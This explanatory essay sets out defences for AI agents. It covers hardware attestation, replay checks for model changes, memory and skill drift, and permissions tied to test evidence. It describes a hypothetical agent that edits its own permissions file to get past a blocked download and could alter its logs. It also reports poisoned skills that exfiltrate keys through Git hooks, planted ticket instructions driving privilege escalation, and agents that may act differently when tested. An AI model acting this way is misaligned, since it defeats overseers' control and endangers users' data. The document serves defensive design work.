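A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and that software can hash the weights file. The processor then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier releases a credential only if the signature is valid and the hashes are on an approved list.

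If Dana's company ran its own model this way, it would have good evidence that the approved weights were loaded, and it could detect if a retrained copy had replaced them. But it would have no evidence that the weights were safe or that the text reaching the model was harmless. Zhou points out that an agent in protected hardware is still a threat if it can silently acquire new tools.

For a hosted model, the provider would have to use such hardware and share the signed measurements. The company could then confirm that Tuesday's weights were the same as Monday's, though it still couldn't examine them.

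Checking certificates is fast. Zhou's basic version takes 97 microseconds, and a version that lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing all of it takes 13.8 milliseconds. In tests with 5 to 20 agents making real model calls, Zhou's checks and records added less than 0.02% in total to the running time. These figures don't include the overhead of running a model in protected hardware, which requires suitable processors and probably slows the model somewhat. Somebody also has to approve new hashes whenever the software around the model changes.

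Without such hardware, a verifier can replay recorded requests and compare the answers, since many models give nearly the same answer to the same input under fixed settings. Zhou derives a limit on what a cheat could get away with. If *n* replays all match, the share of answers that differ from the approved model's is at most:

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the risk of error the verifier accepts. If α is 5%, up to about 14% of answers could still differ after 20 matching replays, and up to about 3% after 100. The method works better for some models than others. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8.

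Dana's company can't run a closed model itself, but it could record the answers to 100 requests on the day it approves the agent and send the same requests every morning. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider had updated the model. This takes 100 model calls a day, and one check would cover all 200 laptops.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes a tighter link, in which an agent's private key generates all of its weights. That wouldn't work for Dana's agent because its model got its weights from training.

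### Memory that changes every run

The coding agents' model version, instructions and tool list might change a few times a month, so hashing them is practical. Their memory could change much more often. If each of the company's 1,000 daily tasks adds one note, and the hash includes memory, the company has to approve 1,000 new values a day. At ten minutes each, the approvals would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time.

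Zhou leaves memory out of the hash. Zhou argues that tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while memory and conversation affect which action the agent chooses and change constantly. A person should therefore approve the tools, and the system should record the rest for later checks. This is workable, but the approval doesn't cover memory and conversation, which change the most.

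Zhao and Zhao take a middle course with their agent Enoch. Each version of its memory must continue from a recorded earlier version but may differ from it. For the coding agent, a signed history of this kind would let an investigator find the task that added a bad note, but it wouldn't stop the agent from acting on the note in the meantime.

### Drift after approval

Recent experiments suggest that memory alone can make an approved agent less safe, even when nobody attacks it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, kept the weights fixed and let agents save lessons from harmless web tasks. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests in a browser. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length:

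| Model | Before | With saved lessons | With extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Long prompts can themselves make models less reliable, but in the control the extra length had little effect, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. In a related experiment with a fixed set of saved lessons, the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

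Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lessons from successful tasks, which describe how to get something done but seldom when to refuse, and so make the agent readier to act. Retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o worse, and no model returned to its original level. Adding lessons about refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. The models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may drift less. Still, every agent in the table would have passed a check of its weights and tools both before and after the change.

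An agent that writes its own skills can save a harmful step and repeat it in later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone uses the repository. The script sends local settings files, which often contain keys, to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends the files out again, even though the new request is harmless.

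To measure this, they combined four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of saving skills, making 21 combinations. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skill files. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the results show what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary work goes wrong. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

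Checking the skills greatly reduced harm. In Mao and colleagues' defence, one program marks the unsafe passages in each new skill, and another deletes or narrows them but can't add text. For later tasks, the system favours useful, low-risk skills, and it retires any that lead to harm. With OpenClaw as the agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The repairs sometimes removed steps that harmless tasks needed. A gentler version kept more of those steps and still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

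Training can have a similar effect on weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. It recommends a short round of safety training afterwards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also lists work in which drift spreads from one agent to others, so a review of one agent's files may miss where a problem started.

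### Four responses to a change

**Approval tied to a version** suits the parts of an agent that change rarely. For example, a platform team can approve version 12 of a coding agent for 200 laptops in one decision, and version 13 gets no credentials until the team approves it too. But urgent security fixes have to wait in the same queue as small edits.

Fresh tests are a better basis for deciding on the agent's permissions than the edit itself. After the provider's update, the company could run the agent on old repairs, some with planted instructions, and restore access if it passes. The drift experiments suggest testing with the agent's current memory loaded, because a clean copy might pass while the agents on the laptops fail. By Zhou's formula, 100 tests without a failure show only that the agent fails at most about 3% of the time on similar tasks. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about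 300 tests without a failure.

A credential can carry the results to other companies. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a way for a service to check an agent's model, instance and attestation evidence at login. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example of a signed credential with an overall score of 0.785 on a general test of agents' abilities, and separate scores for skills such as planning and tool use. These scores measure competence, not resistance to planted instructions. The example also includes a hash of the test data but not of the agent, so the score's signature would still be valid if the agent changed after the test.

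**Reduced access until review** lets the agent keep doing some work. After an unexpected change, the coding agent could still read the billing code and run tests in its sandbox, but not query the database or open pull requests. If every new note triggered this, the agent would never have full access. The company could instead set new notes and skills aside, check them each night, and let the agent load the approved ones the next morning. Dana's agent would learn the rounding fix a day late, which seems an acceptable delay.

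### Permissions that depend on evidence

The fourth response adjusts access according to which evidence of safety still applies. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, Shajari separates two properties of a test result. It is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions under which someone obtained it still hold. Only results with both properties count. What the agent may do is then:

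effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

The ceiling is the most that the agent's principal has allowed, and the result can never exceed it. For the coding agent, the process might go like this:

1. In September the agent passes a test with planted instructions. The result supports the claim that it resists them, and the company's policy requires this claim before the agent may open pull requests.
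2. On Tuesday the provider replaces the model.
3. September's result is still valid but no longer applicable, because it concerns a different model. The claim loses its support.
4. The policy withdraws permission to open pull requests but leaves permission to read code.
5. Any approval issued before the change now fails its version check.
6. If the new model passes the test, the agent gets its permission back.

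Authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari tested this with a trading agent whose ceiling was $30,000 an order. In a normal market, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved outside the conditions of its earlier tests, the agent lost live trading and could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It regained its authority when normal conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence still allowed it to place live orders of up to $5,000. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, which had no effect on the agent's access.

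Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but Shajari doesn't report the new limits. He didn't test an agent that learns or rewrites itself, or one that earns wider access over time. He built the system and wrote the test scenarios himself. The tests show that the software follows its rules in a simulated market, but not that it prevents more harm than a simpler system, such as one that reruns the policy after every listed change. Recalculating authority took under 4 microseconds, but he measured this locally and with different rules from the trading ones.

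The design rests on several assumptions, most of which Shajari acknowledges:

- The system has to notice the change. An unannounced model update leaves the old permissions in place.
- Someone has to list correctly which evidence depends on which conditions. The tests used a prepared list and couldn't show what happens when an entry is missing.
- The evidence has to be honest. An attacker who can forge good results could gain access, and one who can forge bad results could keep shutting the agent down.
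- The agent has to behave in use as it did in the tests. An agent that can recognise a test might not.
- The agent must be unable to change the policy, the ceiling or the version numbers.

For Dana's company, steps 1 to 4 would be useful even as a written table of permissions and the tests each one requires. The full system makes more sense for an agent that trades with real money, where conditions can change within minutes.

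Shajari also proposes keeping a self-modified agent inactive or restricted until the system has determined what the new version is allowed to do. Otherwise the new version could use permissions that its predecessor earned. He hasn't built this part, but the nightly check of notes and skills would be a simple form of it.

### Keeping an agent away from its own permissions

Every control in this section depends on the last of those assumptions, so an agent should have no way to edit its own grants, the policies that apply to it or the logs of what it did. In Lampson's terms, the access matrix itself needs protecting, and no agent should be able to write to its own row.

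The agent can still take part in decisions about itself. Enoch can help check a new version of itself, but by default people control the release of secrets and the promotion of new versions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) objects to controls that an agent runs itself, because someone can persuade the agent to ignore them. It proposes keys held in hardware and human-signed limits on the agent's authority.

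An agent can easily break the rule when its permissions are kept in a local settings file. Suppose the harness reads the agent's list of permitted commands from a file in Dana's home folder, and the agent runs under her account without a sandbox. A test fails because the agent isn't allowed to download a package. The agent opens the file, adds the download command and finishes the job after the next restart. It may have meant no harm, and no attacker was involved. If the log is in the same folder, the agent can edit that too.

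To prevent this, an administrator's account should own the settings, the harness's program files and its start-up scripts, and the agent's account should have read-only access to them. The agent can then ask for the download command, but somebody else has to add it. The harness should also send each log entry to another machine as soon as it is written.

A directory is better protected from the start, because the coding agent's token doesn't let the agent change it. Editing a file on the laptop can't make the test database accept a wider request. One indirect route remains, because many companies keep their access policies as files in a code repository. An agent that can write to that repository could include a policy change in an otherwise ordinary pull request. Policies should therefore have their own repository and reviewers.

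Giving an agent directory-administrator rights removes the advantage. Suppose a company's help-desk agent adds new employees to groups, and someone gives it full administrator rights to save time. It can then add itself to any role, loosen any policy, register a second agent with more access or turn off logging. An instruction planted in a support ticket could trigger this, and the damage could reach the whole company instead of one laptop.

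Even if the help-desk agent can't edit its own entry, it could add permissions to a group it already belongs to, or reset an administrator's password and log in as that person. The company should therefore give it only the right to add staff to a fixed list of ordinary groups. For anything else, the agent can submit a request, and a separate service can check whether the change would widen the access of the agent, its owner or any agent it has created. If so, a person other than the owner should decide. The logs should go to a system where directory administrators, human or not, can't delete them.
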